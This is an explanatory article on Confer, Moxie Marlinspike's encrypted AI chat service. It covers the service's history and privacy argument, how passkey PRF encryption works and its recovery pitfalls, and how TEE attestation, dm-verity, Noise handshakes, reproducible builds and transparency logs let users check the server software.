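# Confer, Moxie Marlinspike's private AI chat: how it works and how far its privacy can be checked

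## What Confer is and why Marlinspike built it

Confer is an AI chat service that Moxie Marlinspike, the creator of the private messenger Signal, opened to the public in December 2025. A user types a question, and a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives) writes an answer. According to Techlomedia's *Signal Founder Launches Confer*, it looks so much like ChatGPT that users have nothing new to learn. The operator of an ordinary chatbot, the company that runs the service and its servers, can read what users write, but Confer's App Store listing says of users' chats, folders, memories and attachments that "we can't read them, train on them, or hand them over."

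Johannsen (2026) tried Confer in late January for the online retailer Galaxus and described it in *Confer is an AI chatbot with end-to-end encryption*. Confer then ran only in a web browser and had folders for sorting conversations and a tool for importing old ones from ChatGPT. Users signed in with an email address or a Google account, plus a passkey, which is a login credential stored on their device or in their password manager and unlocked with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Confer has since added an iPhone app, and the features in its App Store listing include photos, file attachments and a memory that carries facts about the user from one chat to the next.

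At launch, full access to Confer cost $34.99 a month and included unlimited messages and chats and what Confer called advanced models. Free users got a basic model, 20 messages a day and five active chats. One user copied Confer's price table into *Confer*, a thread on the Privacy Guides forum, and IBTimes UK's *Go Ahead, Tell It Everything* gives the same limits. Johannsen reports 25 free messages and a cap of two folders, but the figure of 20 has more support. The terms were the same when Rebel Tech Alliance's *So, you want to use AI privately* compared private chatbots some time after launch, while Confer was still web-only. The reviewer noted that free users who don't need their old chats can delete one and start another. Two rivals in that comparison, Maple and Venice, charged $20 and $18 a month. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal’s founder is building a private chatbot* warns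 that the free model may decline questions that Chinese censors would block, and that paying users can choose other models.

### From the first post to late 2026

Marlinspike let the public try Confer in December 2025, a month before most of the press coverage appeared. He also published "Confessions to a data lake" that month, explaining why he built the service. In January 2026 he published "Private inference", which explains how the servers run the model without exposing the text. On 13 January, Goodin (2026) brought the project to a wide audience in Ars Technica with *Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike wants to do for AI what he did*, which described Confer as still in a trial phase. The same day, Marlinspike wrote on X that many people had been using Confer "over the past few weeks" and that he was working to expand its capacity. He compared the growth to Signal's early traffic milestones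 of one, ten and a hundred messages a second, but didn't say which of them Confer had reached.

In March 2026 Marlinspike announced that he would also help build Confer's privacy technology into Meta AI, the assistant from the company that owns WhatsApp. According to the announcement, quoted in Muffett's *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta*, Confer "continues to operate as an independent entity". It was still operating in late November. Constantin (2026), in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*, describes Marlinspike as running the service and repeating its central promise that only users can read their chats.

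### Marlinspike and Signal

Moxie Marlinspike is a pseudonym. The man who uses it founded a security startup, Whisper Systems, and joined Twitter when it bought the company, according to *Trying to bring normality to the Internet* (2020), a MetaFilter post about Anna Wiener's New Yorker profile of him. He then built Signal, co-founded the nonprofit behind it and became the first chief executive of its operating company. He also designed its encryption method, the Signal Protocol, which the introduction to Conversations with Tyler's *Moxie Marlinspike on Cryptography, Privacy, and Mass Surveillance* (2026) credits with securing WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and Skype as well. The WhatsApp work, completed in 2016, reached the most people. It encrypted messages by default for billions of users, most of whom had never sought out encryption. He stepped down as Signal's chief executive in January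 2022 after nearly ten years, according to Platformer's *Signal gets a new CEO*.

Signal largely made existing cryptography easier to use. People could already encrypt email with a program called PGP, but they had to create and exchange keys themselves, and Goodin recalls how easily they made mistakes. Signal did that work automatically. Marlinspike wants Confer to do the same for AI chat, and his record has made some people more patient with the project. One participant in the Privacy Guides thread complained of thin documentation and unnamed models, but said they would probably have dismissed Confer if Marlinspike weren't involved. His record is a good reason to look closely at Confer's design, but Signal's history can't show whether that design works, because Signal never had to do what a chatbot's server does.

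### Why a chatbot is harder to encrypt than a message

Suppose someone writes "clinic at nine" to a friend. Cryptographers call this readable message plaintext. Shifting each letter three places along the alphabet turns it into "folqlf dw qlqh", which is ciphertext. The key is the number three, and anyone who knows it can shift the letters back. An eavesdropper without the key needs at most 25 guesses to break this cipher. Modern ciphers scramble the text far more thoroughly and often use a key of 32 bytes, or 256 binary digits. That allows 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, which is too many for any computer to try.

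A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed calculation produces from any file or text, without a key. Even a small change to the input produces a very different hash. The common method SHA-256 turns "hello" into a string that starts with 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that starts with 185f8db3. People use hashes to check that a program they downloaded is the one its publisher released. Confer uses them to identify the software on its servers.

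With end-to-end encryption, only the endpoints of a conversation can decrypt it, not the company carrying it. When two people text over Signal, the sender's phone encrypts the message and the recipient's phone decrypts it. Signal's server passes the message along but does not have the key. On most of the web, the company receiving the data can decrypt it. A shop's website, for example, encrypts an order on its way from the customer's phone, then decrypts it on arrival because the shop has to know what to send. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, starts from the assumption behind secure messengers that the content at each end is private to the people in the conversation.

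A chatbot is more like the shop than the postal worker, because the server has to run the model on the user's actual words. If someone asks what to cook with rice and two eggs, the software converts the words to numbers, passes the numbers through billions of learned values, picks a likely next piece of text, and repeats the process until the recipe is complete. Running a trained model on a prompt to produce a response is called inference, and every step of it depends on the question. Given only "folqlf dw qlqh" and no key, an ordinary model can't reliably answer a question about clinic hours, and it couldn't get anything useful from text encrypted with a modern cipher.

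The provider of an ordinary cloud chatbot can read its users' conversations, as *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) notes in an analysis of Meta's plans. In *Online inference with LLMs is a security and privacy risk*, Olejnik lists what people put into their prompts, including passwords, medical details and business data, and adds that some smaller platforms relay the prompts through several other services. The text normally has the same protection as an online order on its way to the first server, and is exposed once it arrives. Meta wanted AI to summarise WhatsApp messages that its own servers cannot read, and its *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes the difficulty of doing so without giving up the privacy those messages already had. The cryptographer Matthew Green thought this conflict serious enough to ask, in *Let's talk about AI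 and end-to-end encryption* (2025), whether end-to-end encrypted privacy has a future at all.

One way to avoid relying on a server is to run the model on the user's own computer with programs such as LM Studio and GPT4All, which the Freedom of the Press Foundation recommends as free alternatives. But the computer has to be powerful enough to run the model. Confer instead runs the model on servers, inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a computer that the processor isolates so that the machine's administrator should be unable to read or alter what runs there. The user's device encrypts the prompt, and the TEE decrypts it, runs the model and encrypts the answer before sending it back.

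The plaintext therefore still exists for a moment on a machine that belongs to someone else. *Confidential Inference*, a research sketch from Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, says such systems aim to keep data encrypted except during processing, which happens only in a restricted, verifiable environment. Because of that exception, people dispute Confer's use of the term "end-to-end encryption", which in effect counts the TEE as one of the ends. A participant in the Privacy Guides thread called this a misuse of the term. Another would reserve it for homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on ciphertext, so the server returns an encrypted answer without ever decrypting the question. The objection to the wording is reasonable, because users who know the term from Signal will expect that no server ever handles their plaintext. But it doesn't address how well the TEE protects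 that plaintext, which matters more to someone deciding what to type.

### The argument of "Confessions to a data lake"

Marlinspike's argument begins with what people tell chatbots. Unlike a search engine, which takes keywords and returns links, a chatbot answers in sentences and keeps the conversation going, and people respond by telling it about their fears, their business dealings and things they have done wrong. Gizmodo's *Signal’s Founder Turns His Attention to AI’s Privacy Problem* quotes him calling language models the first major technology medium that "actively invites confession."

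He thinks the form of these confessions matters more than their content. Searching for a divorce lawyer reveals only that someone has reached a decision, while a person who asks a chatbot whether their marriage is worth saving lays out their doubts and excuses in the order they occur. The operator then has a record of how that person reasons and where they are unsure. "You get an answer; they get everything," Marlinspike writes, as quoted in heise online's *Confer*.

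Marlinspike predicts that companies will sell access to this knowledge through advertising, which will work unusually well because it can draw on everything the user has confided. He compares it to a third party paying a person's therapist to talk them into something. heise online noted in January 2026 that OpenAI was considering advertisements in ChatGPT, and that Google and Meta already had large advertising businesses to support their AI work. The incentive is therefore clear, but the therapist comparison also assumes that operators would let advertisers shape conversations to a harmful degree, which is a guess about their future conduct.

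Finally, Marlinspike argues that an honest interface should match what happens beneath it. Signal looks like a private conversation between two people because it is one. ChatGPT and Claude look the same, but the companies behind them can access the text. He repeated the point in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, recorded in October 2026, saying that the user seems to be talking with a friend, "but actually, it's a huge group chat with many, many more people."

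This part of the argument doesn't depend on the forecast about advertising, since a chatbot would still look more private than it is even if its operator never sold an advertisement. But it isn't enough to justify Confer, because an operator could make its interface honest by putting a notice above the text box saying that staff may read what users type. To justify encryption, Marlinspike also needs the premise that people gain something from a private chat that they would lose if they knew the chat wasn't private.

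His evidence for that premise is anecdotal. He told Goodin that users had described life-changing conversations on Confer, in part because they could include information they hadn't felt free to share with ChatGPT. People who seek out a private chatbot in its first weeks are hardly typical, and nobody has counted how many others hold back. The stories also don't quite fit his argument that chatbot interfaces deceive users. Those who kept things from ChatGPT already knew or suspected that others could read their chats, so they couldn't freely use it for the questions that mattered most to them. That seems a better argument for Confer than deception, since it would hold even if every chatbot carried a clear warning.

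### Would an opt-out be enough?

Most large chatbots let users exclude their conversations from training, and all of them publish privacy policies. A sceptic can say that this addresses the real worry for free, since a company that breaks its published policy risks lawsuits and regulatory action. Users also keep access to the strongest models. Confer runs open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, and Rebel Tech Alliance found that these lacked some abilities of the leading models. For someone who minds only that their words might train the next model, switching off training is a reasonable answer, and $35 a month is a lot to pay for Confer's stronger protection.

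An opt-out governs what the company does with the text, though, and the company still holds it in readable form. Goodin lists several exceptions. Google may have people read Gemini chats. A company can still use conversations to enforce its terms of service after the user has opted out of default storage. Courts can override the settings, as one did in 2025 when it ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs, including chats that users had deleted. A privacy policy also doesn't stop a thief who copies the database from reading the chats. All of this can happen even if the operator is honest. OpenAI could follow its policy fully and still have contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, which Constantin notes The Next Web had reported in September 2026.

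The objection therefore holds for training but not for access. A company that offers an opt-out is promising not to do something it could still do, whereas Marlinspike claims that Confer is unable to do it. His claim is much stronger, and harder to establish. Confer's users still have to trust the makers of the processors and whoever wrote the software inside the TEE. They can check part of this through remote attestation, in which the server proves to the user's device which software it is running.

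### Three claims in one sentence

The sentence in Confer's App Store listing combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that the company cannot read chats. This must be true both while chats are stored, where it depends on keys that only the user has, and during inference, where it depends on the TEE.

The first claim, that Confer can't read chats, largely implies that it can't train on them either. But the software inside the TEE does see the plaintext, so users can trust this only as far as they can check that the software doesn't send a copy elsewhere. Not training on chats doesn't imply being unable to read them, since a company that offers an ordinary training opt-out can still read the chats.

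The claim that Confer cannot hand chats over is the easiest to read too much into. Confer can surrender whatever it holds, which includes encrypted conversations and some facts about the people who wrote them. Its App Store listing states that the company may collect contact information and identifiers and link them to the user's identity. Johannsen, who found it odd that a private chatbot had a Google login, concluded that the service protects what people say but does not make them anonymous. The promise therefore covers the content of conversations but not their metadata, such as the account, the time and the network address. Even for content, the promise has to hold if a court orders the company to change its software so that the next conversation is readable, which requires more than the files on Confer's disks being unreadable today.

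## Giving the user a key that Confer does not hold

Confer stores users' chats on its servers so that someone can start a conversation on a phone and continue it on a laptop. To keep Confer from reading the chats, the phone or laptop has to encrypt each one before sending it, using a key that both devices have and Confer doesn't. Sending that key through Confer's servers would give it to Confer, so the devices need another way to share it, one that people who have never thought about encryption keys can manage.

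### Phrases, passwords and keys kept in one app

Many encrypted services generate a long random key and show it to the user as a phrase or code to write down. Nobody can guess such a code, but the user has to keep it safe for years and type it into each new device. *A Mixed-Methods Study on User Experiences and Challenges of Recovery Codes* (Höltervennhoff, Wöhler and colleagues, 2024) calls these codes critical for end-to-end encrypted services, because the company itself cannot access the data. Anyone who gets hold of the code can also use it, and a fake copy of the website can trick the user into entering it.

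An app can instead compute the key from a password. People can remember passwords, but they often choose ones that others can guess. The operator, or a thief with a copy of its database, could try passwords on the stored ciphertext without the user noticing. Even if the computation were slow enough to allow only 10,000 guesses a second, trying a billion likely passwords would take about 28 hours. Having one password for encryption and another for logging in also confuses people. According to a talk at Matrix Conference (2025), users of Matrix, an encrypted chat network, commonly ask why they have two passwords.

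The app can also create a key and keep it on the device, where the user never sees it. The user then has nothing to remember, but a key created on a phone isn't available on a laptop. This would have worked badly for Confer, which launched only in the browser, because clearing a site's data would delete the key. PayPerQ, another AI chat service, used to store conversations only on the user's device by default. Ahlborg writes in *Introducing Passkey-Encrypted Chats* that people who moved from laptop to phone couldn't see their history, and that PayPerQ adopted passkeys to fix this.

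### From a passkey to an encryption key

Confer relies on the user's password manager to move the key between devices. Apple Passwords, Google Password Manager and 1Password already copy passkeys between a person's devices. If an app can derive an encryption key from a passkey, every device with that passkey can derive the same key.

When a user creates a passkey, the password manager generates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it gives to the website. At each login the website sends a random challenge, the password manager signs it with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the public key. As Trail of Bits' *The cryptography behind passkeys* explains, a passkey works only for the website it was created for, so a fake site can't use it. But the signature only proves who the user is and doesn't give the app a secret for encrypting chats.

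WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, has an optional extension for that purpose called PRF, short for pseudorandom function. The output of such a function looks random, but the same secret and the same input always produce it again. An app can use PRF to encrypt a chat as follows:

1. The app asks the browser for a passkey login and attaches a salt, a value that doesn't have to be secret but must stay the same.
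2. The browser adds a fixed label to the salt and hashes the two together. The label keeps websites from obtaining values that the passkey's secret produces for other purposes, such as logging in to the computer.
3. The password manager or the device checks the user's fingerprint, face or PIN.
4. The password manager combines the hash with a secret key belonging to that passkey and returns 32 bytes.
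5. The app derives one or more subkeys from those 32 bytes, for example one for chats and another for attachments.
6. The app encrypts the chat on the device with a subkey and uploads only the ciphertext.

Written as a formula, the calculation up to the fourth step is:

output = HMAC-SHA-256(K, SHA-256("WebAuthn PRF" + a zero byte + salt))

K is the passkey's secret 32-byte key, and HMAC is a standard way of mixing a secret key into a hash. If K and the salt stay the same, the user's devices will get the same 32 bytes every time. The salt is useless to anyone without K, but if the app lost or changed the salt, the user would get a different output and could no longer open old chats.

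The check in the third step is compulsory. mera's *Passkeys and the PRF extension*, from the documentation of a software library that uses PRF, explains that each passkey has two such functions, one for requests where the device has verified its owner and one for requests where it hasn't. Websites can use only the first. The fifth step is standard practice. Yubico's *A Developer’s Guide to Deriving Keys with WebAuthn PRF and YubiKeys* treats the 32 bytes as a raw secret that the app must turn into a usable encryption key.

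Confer's published code includes a salt in the login request and uses the 32 bytes in the reply as root key material, the secret from which its other keys come. In the Privacy Guides thread *Confer*, a developer who went through Confer's code repositories describes only server software, so their account doesn't show how the app derives those other keys or which cipher it uses for stored chats. The scheme depends on the app not sending the key to Confer. Trail of Bits raises this risk for any encryption in a web page, since the operator supplies the page's code.

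The key pair in a passkey signs login challenges and encrypts nothing. The 32 bytes come from K, which Trail of Bits describes as a separate random key. Password managers can create K in different ways. A volunteer who built a PRF prototype for the password manager Bitwarden, described in *Support for Storing PRF-Capable Passkeys in Bitwarden Vault*, derived it from the private key to avoid changing how Bitwarden stores passkeys. The same volunteer found that 1Password stores a separate secret beside the private key. In both designs, someone who learned the 32 bytes still couldn't work out the private key or log in with it. People often take the passkey itself for the encryption key. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, for example, advises readers of its newsletter to think of passkeys as "an encryption key tied to your specific device." A passkey is also tied to one device only if the user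 keeps it somewhere that doesn't sync, such as a USB security key.

The idea of using passkeys this way predates Confer. In a July 2020 notice, the Chromium developer Adam Langley proposed adding PRF to the browser and gave encrypting user data as its purpose (Langley 2020, *Intent to Ship*). He gave the same purpose in a second notice (Langley 2023). PRF is now part of an official web standard, W3C's *Web Authentication*. Filippo Valsorda had also built a tool that encrypts files with passkeys, and *Encrypting Files with Passkeys and age* describes encrypting a file on a Mac and decrypting it on an iPhone.

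Valsorda's tool uses a new PRF input for every file, so each file needs its own fingerprint or PIN check. A program that steals the output for one file can't open the rest. In a chat app, the same design would require a check for every old conversation the user opened. Confer's single root secret is far more convenient, but malware that copied it once could decrypt every stored chat it could get hold of.

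### One chat, two devices and a lost passkey

Suppose Ana has an iPhone and a MacBook, keeps her passkeys in Apple Passwords and signed up for Confer by email. On the phone, she starts a chat about whether to leave her job. She unlocks her passkey with Face ID, the app derives its keys from it, and Confer receives and stores the ciphertext.

That evening Ana opens Confer on the laptop, and Confer emails her a sign-in link. People who tested the service in March 2026 for a Bitwarden forum thread, *Encryption (PRF) via Windows Hello passkey?*, found that this link opened the account without the passkey, but a new session needed the passkey to unlock the chats. Ana touches the fingerprint reader. Apple has already copied the passkey to the laptop, so the laptop produces the same 32 bytes and decrypts the chat.

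If her laptop ran Windows, she could keep the passkey in a password manager that works on both systems, such as 1Password, or have the laptop use the passkey on her phone over Bluetooth. Early versions of iOS 18 had a bug in the Bluetooth method that could destroy data. Apple fixed it in version 18.4, according to *Passkeys & WebAuthn PRF for End-to-End Encryption (2026)* (Delitz, 2025).

A year later, Ana finds an entry for Confer in her password manager and, remembering that she signs in by email, deletes it from all her devices. The next emailed link still works. Confer can give her back her account and subscription and send her every encrypted chat it holds, but neither she nor Confer can decrypt them. A new passkey would have a different K and produce a different 32 bytes, and nobody could guess the old ones. Her best hope is to copy the text from a browser she hasn't closed, because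 the testers found that Firefox kept the chats unlocked until they quit the program.

Confer could avoid this outcome by keeping a spare copy of Ana's key, but then it could also read her chats and hand them over.

### Which devices and password managers work

PRF works only if the browser, the operating system and the password manager all support it. When Confer opened in December 2025, Apple's password manager supported it on macOS 15 and iOS 18, Google's did in desktop Chrome, and so did 1Password, going by the dates in mera's *Authenticator support*. Windows Hello, the part of Windows that handles fingerprints, faces and PINs, did not. But Confer's error message told people with unsupported browsers to use a device with "Face ID, Touch ID, Windows Hello, etc.", according to a copy in *Private Inference*, a Hacker News discussion of Marlinspike's January post.

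Bitwarden users had the most trouble. In January 2026 Confer told one paying Bitwarden customer to try again with 1Password, and the customer asked in *Encryption key support for Confer.to / supporting PRF Encryption with Passkey storage* whether to switch. Others in that thread reported the same failure on Windows, Linux and Android, though some got in with a YubiKey, a USB security key. A Mac user in the Privacy Guides thread couldn't find any way in. They used Bitwarden, avoided iCloud, which Apple's password manager requires, and thought their YubiKeys needed a fingerprint reader, though a PIN is enough. Proton Pass, another password manager, worked for several people in the thread.

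Support on Windows arrived with the February 2026 update to Windows 11. *WebAuthn L3 Support in Credential Managers* (Delitz, 2026) points out that Microsoft didn't document the change. Users therefore discovered it by testing, some of them on Confer. In March, Windows Hello unlocked Confer for one tester in Firefox but not in Chrome or Edge. Another tester failed with Firefox on one computer but succeeded on a laptop. Chrome and Edge added support in version 147, which was released in April for Chrome. Windows 10 still lacks support.

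| Where the user keeps the passkey | Around Confer's launch | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Passwords | Worked on macOS 15 and iOS 18 | Works |
| Google Password Manager | Worked in desktop Chrome | Works, including on Android |
| Windows Hello | Failed | Works on updated Windows 11 |
| 1Password | Worked | Works |
| Proton Pass | Worked for early Confer users | Works |
| Bitwarden | Failed | Depends on the platform |

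The August results come from Delitz, who also found that Keeper and Enpass worked and that Dashlane and NordPass failed. He writes for Corbado, which sells tools for measuring passkey support and so has a commercial interest in showing that support is patchy. But mera's tests in June also found that Bitwarden and Dashlane failed in desktop Chrome. Both sets of tests cover PRF in general, and Confer may behave differently where support is partial. If Chrome's setting for saving passwords and passkeys is turned off, Chrome may save a new passkey in the local browser profile, where PRF doesn't work, even though Google's manager supports PRF.

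Linux has no built-in equivalent of Apple Passwords or Windows Hello. A 2026 talk, *Credentials for Linux*, describes a project that is trying to provide the missing connection between browsers and the system. Linux users therefore need a security key or a suitable password manager.

In an email of 21 April 2026, which a user copied into *Support for Storing PRF-Capable Passkeys in Bitwarden Vault*, Marlinspike announced that when Confer can't create a suitable passkey, it now offers a 64-character recovery code that the user can save like an ordinary password. The email presents this as a fallback for Bitwarden users on Linux. However, Delitz reports that Bitwarden succeeded every time on Linux with Firefox. Bitwarden may have improved between April and August, but his figures for it come from small numbers of volunteers, so it may still fail for some Linux users.

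Sixty-four hexadecimal digits would encode exactly 32 bytes, so the code may be the root secret written out, though the email doesn't explain how Confer creates it. Either way, Confer has gone back to the written-down code for these users. The code works with any password manager but lacks the passkey's protection against fake websites.

### Should passkeys encrypt data at all?

Ana's mistake closely resembles one that Tim Cappalli, who speaks and writes about passkey standards, described in February 2026 in *Please, please, please stop using passkeys for encrypting user data*. An imagined user, Erika, protects her messaging app's backups with a passkey. Months later she deletes the passkey, having forgotten what it was for. After another year she gets a new phone and recovers her account with her phone number, but she can't open the backups, which include photos of people who have died.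 Cappalli shows the deletion screens of Apple Passwords, Google Password Manager and Bitwarden, and argues that nobody could tell from them what they would lose.

He accepts PRF only for unlocking a password manager, because password managers usually have other ways in, such as a master password or a recovery key. He asks everyone else to stop using it. If they won't, he wants websites to warn users at the start and publish a page explaining what the passkey protects, and he wants password managers to show a warning before deleting the passkey. Willison (2026) shared the plea in a post of the same title, explaining that users lose their passkeys "all the time". SimpleWebAuthn, a programming library for passkeys, calls PRF a "footgun" and deliberately does nothing to make it easier to use.

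If only the user can decrypt the data, losing the key means losing the data, whether the key is a passkey, a password or a phrase on paper. Erika would have been no better off if she had thrown away a sheet of paper with 24 words on it. Passkeys are arguably the safest of the three for most people, because the large password managers back them up automatically.

But she would have been less likely to throw away a 24-word phrase, because someone who copies one out under a warning never to lose it knows that it matters. People think of a login as replaceable, because they often reset forgotten passwords and lose nothing. This is the strongest part of Cappalli's argument, and the automatic backups don't solve the problem, since a password manager that copies passkeys to every device also removes them from every device when the user deletes them. Trail of Bits adds that a platform can ban a user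 or delete passkeys by accident, which would leave the user without their data.

Confer's users are in a somewhat better position than Erika. She used her passkey once and then forgot about it, while regular Confer users have to unlock their chats with theirs in each new session, which reminds them what it does. Someone who comes back after a year away has had no such reminder. How much a user stands to lose also varies. A list of recipes is easy to replace, but Marlinspike built Confer for the kind of conversation people would have with a therapist, and some users will want to keep those conversations.

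Delitz takes a middle position. He considers encryption the purpose of PRF, but advises developers to treat PRF as an optional enhancement and to build the recovery route before they release the feature. Confer instead required PRF at launch and added the recovery code four months later, which people who couldn't create a suitable passkey could use instead.

A service can also give the same user both a passkey and a recovery code. It generates a random key for the chats, encrypts one copy of that key with the passkey's output and another with the recovery code, and stores both encrypted copies. The user can then decrypt the chats with either the passkey or the code, and the operator still can't read them. With this design, Ana could have deleted her passkey and still read her chats, as long as she had kept the code. But a thief who found the code and got into her account could read them too.

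## Checking the server before sending a message

Ana's passkey protects her chats while Confer stores them, but it can't hide a new message from the server, because the model has to process the decrypted text. Her laptop therefore needs to check which software will decrypt a message before sending it. Marlinspike's January 2026 post "Private inference" describes how Confer does this. As the software starts, the server's hardware takes fingerprints of it and signs them. Ana's laptop then compares the fingerprints with a public record of Confer's releases. If they don't match, the laptop should send nothing.

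### What the hardware records at startup

A virtual machine (VM) is a program that behaves like a complete computer, with its own operating system and disk. Confer runs its server software in a confidential VM, which is a VM entirely inside a TEE.

The TEE records hashes, called measurements, of three things that load early when the VM starts: the Linux kernel, the initial disk and the command line. The kernel is the core of the operating system. The initial disk is a small, temporary set of files with the tools for opening the main disk. The command line is a short text with settings for the kernel.

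COCOON's *TDX and Guest Images*, the documentation of an AI network from Telegram, shows where the measurements go in a similar design on Intel processors. The TEE keeps them in registers, which are small protected stores. One register holds the measurement of the firmware that starts the VM, another holds the kernel's, and a third covers both the initial disk and the command line. Software can add to the registers for the kernel and the command line, but can't overwrite them. Each addition follows the same rule:

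new value = SHA-384(old value, followed by SHA-384(new item))

SHA-384 is a hash function in the same family as SHA-256, with a longer output. Because each value of the register depends on everything recorded before it, a malicious program that loads late can't reset the register to the value it would have had without that program.

Most of Confer's software is on the main disk, rather than in the kernel or the initial disk. The README in openinertia's *Confer Image*, a copy of one of Confer's code repositories under another GitHub account, lists the main disk's contents as the Linux distribution Ubuntu 24.04, drivers for NVIDIA's chips, a program called vLLM that runs language models, and the Java software needed for the Confer proxy, which receives users' messages. Confer checks this disk with a Linux feature called dm-verity, which verifies each part when the kernel reads it. Hashing gigabytes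 of files at every start would be slow and wouldn't catch a file changed afterward.

### One altered file

dm-verity divides the disk into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the hashes together in groups until only one is left, the root hash. This arrangement is a hash tree. To see how it works, take a disk with four blocks and pretend that a hash is just a two-digit number. To combine two hashes, multiply the left one by 3, add the right one and keep the last two digits.

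Now suppose a dishonest operator edits the proxy, in block 3, so that it saves a copy of every message.

| | Released disk | Altered disk |
|---|---|---|
| Block 1, system files | 12 | 12 |
| Block 2, drivers | 47 | 47 |
| Block 3, Confer proxy | 30 | **31** |
| Block 4, settings | 85 | 85 |
| Blocks 1 and 2 combined | 83 | 83 |
| Blocks 3 and 4 combined | 75 | **78** |
| Root hash | 24 | **27** |

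Confer's build process writes the root hash into the kernel command line. The released version would contain "roothash=24" and the altered one "roothash=27". The TEE measures the command line, so the altered version produces a different measurement. Ana's laptop finds no release with that measurement and closes the connection before sending her message.

The operator could try to avoid this by leaving "roothash=24" in the command line and changing only the disk. The measurement would then be correct. But when the kernel read block 3, it would recompute the tree, get 27 rather than 24, and return an error instead of the file.

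With the toy rule, the operator could also cheat by lowering block 4's hash from 85 to 82, which would bring the combined value back to 75. Real hash functions are designed to prevent this, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. A real tree is also much wider than this one. Blocks are usually 4,096 bytes, and a single block of hashes covers 128 of them, so four levels are enough for a ten-gigabyte disk. To check a block, the kernel needs only the hashes between that block and the root, so it can run the check every time it fetches a block from the disk.

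### From the handshake to the first message

Ana's laptop must be able to check that the measurements came from a real TEE, so the hardware puts them in a signed statement called a quote. Cohere, an AI company that sells a confidential service to businesses, explains that the signature depends on keys embedded in the chip. The manufacturer vouches for those keys with certificates that a remote computer can check. Cohere's attestation covers both the main processor and the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model.

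The laptop also needs to verify that its messages will go to the TEE that produced the quote. The usual encrypted web connection can't establish this. *TEEKit*, a set of software components for TEE services, points out that browsers don't give a page access to the certificate that secures its connection. Companies such as Cloudflare, which relay traffic for many websites, can therefore decrypt and alter what passes between the page and the TEE without the page detecting it.

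Confer sets up a second encrypted channel inside the web connection, using a framework called Noise. A developer in the Privacy Guides thread *Confer* called Noise "super niche" and thought it would make building a compatible app painful. Few web developers use it, but WhatsApp and the VPN software WireGuard do, so it isn't an untested invention. Two computers start a Noise channel with a handshake, a short exchange in which they agree on keys. In Confer it goes roughly like this:

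1. Ana's laptop creates a temporary key pair and sends the public half.
2. The TEE replies with its own public key material and the quote.
3. The laptop checks the signature on the quote.
4. The laptop checks that the key named in the quote is the one the server is using in this handshake.
5. The laptop compares the measurements with a signed release in the transparency log.
6. Both sides finish computing the keys for this session, and the laptop encrypts Ana's message and sends it.

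The fourth step protects against an operator who runs the released software in a real TEE but puts an ordinary server in front of it to record everything. The ordinary server could get the TEE's quote and pass it to Ana's laptop. The signature would be valid and the measurements would match, but the quote would contain the TEE's public key, and the ordinary server wouldn't have the matching private key. It could relay the encrypted messages but couldn't read them. Joining a quote to a handshake takes care, and is the subject of a FOSDEM talk by two Google DeepMind engineers, *Attested noise protocol for low TCB trusted execution environments* (2025).

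Services differ in who checks the quote. When the server has AMD processors, a Cohere program on the customer's side checks it, but with Intel processors, a service run by Intel checks it and issues a signed verdict. According to Marlinspike's post, the Confer app checks the quote itself, so users have to trust the app but not another company's verdict.

These steps should not make the chat noticeably slower. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré (2025) built a prototype at Stanford with the same main steps and found the delay negligible with models of around 32 billion parameters. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source system that also combines attestation, a secure channel and a public software log. In tests on a much smaller model, Llama-3 8B, the software added less than 10% to the time the GPU spent running the model on each request, not counting the delay from the TEE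 hardware itself.

### Why Confer needs both reproducible builds and a public log

A measurement is a string of digits that means nothing unless you know what software produced it. Confer publishes its source code, but the server runs files built from that code, so someone has to show that the files match the code.

A volunteer who had read every line of the public repository for XZ, a compression program included in many Linux systems, would have missed its backdoor. *Attestable builds* (2025) explains that the attacker put a malicious file only in the package that XZ's maintainers released. The paper describes reproducible builds, in which the same source always produces bit-for-bit identical files, as the usual remedy. Independent people can then build the software themselves and compare the results.

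Most software doesn't build identically every time by default. Slides from FOSDEM (2024), a free-software conference in Brussels, list timestamps, random values, different compilers, and inputs missing from the build instructions as the usual causes. If a compiler writes the time into a file, two people who build the same source a minute apart will get different hashes. The slides recommend fixing the exact version of every package and building in a sealed environment. Confer does much the same, using a tool called Nix to control the build environment and another called mkosi to assemble the disk.

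Mkosi builds operating system images from the packages of existing Linux distributions instead of compiling everything from source, as *Beyond Yocto*, a post on the forum of the software company Flashbots, explains. Someone who rebuilt Confer's image would therefore confirm that it contains the expected Ubuntu packages, but would still have to trust Ubuntu to have compiled them honestly. That trust is reasonable, since a great many people use the same packages and an attacker couldn't easily tamper with them for Confer alone.

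Reproducible builds don't stop an operator from running two versions of the software. Confer could publish source code that keeps messages private, let anyone rebuild it, and then sign a second version that copies messages and run it only on the server that handles one user's account. If that user's laptop accepted any server software signed by Confer, it would accept the second version too.

The transparency log is meant to make such a version public. Goodin reports that Confer signs each release and publishes it in the log, and that the app accepts only measurements it finds there. For Ana's laptop to accept the second version, Confer would have to add it to the log, where anyone could inspect it. Such logs usually use a hash tree, so if the operator later removed the entry, the root hash would change, and anyone who had kept the old root hash could prove the removal.

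| What a dishonest operator does | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| Changes a file on the disk but keeps the released root hash | The kernel's check fails when it reads the file |
| Starts a changed image that isn't in the log | The user's device finds no matching release and doesn't connect |
| Adds the changed image to the log but publishes only the old source code | Anyone who rebuilds the source gets different measurements |
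| Publishes the change in the source code too | Someone has to read the code and notice |

Without a log, people could check the version they knew about and miss the one Ana was using. They also need reproducible builds to tell what is in a second version once the log shows that it exists. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Private Inference* noted that Apple combines the same methods in Private Cloud Compute, its system for running AI requests on its own servers.

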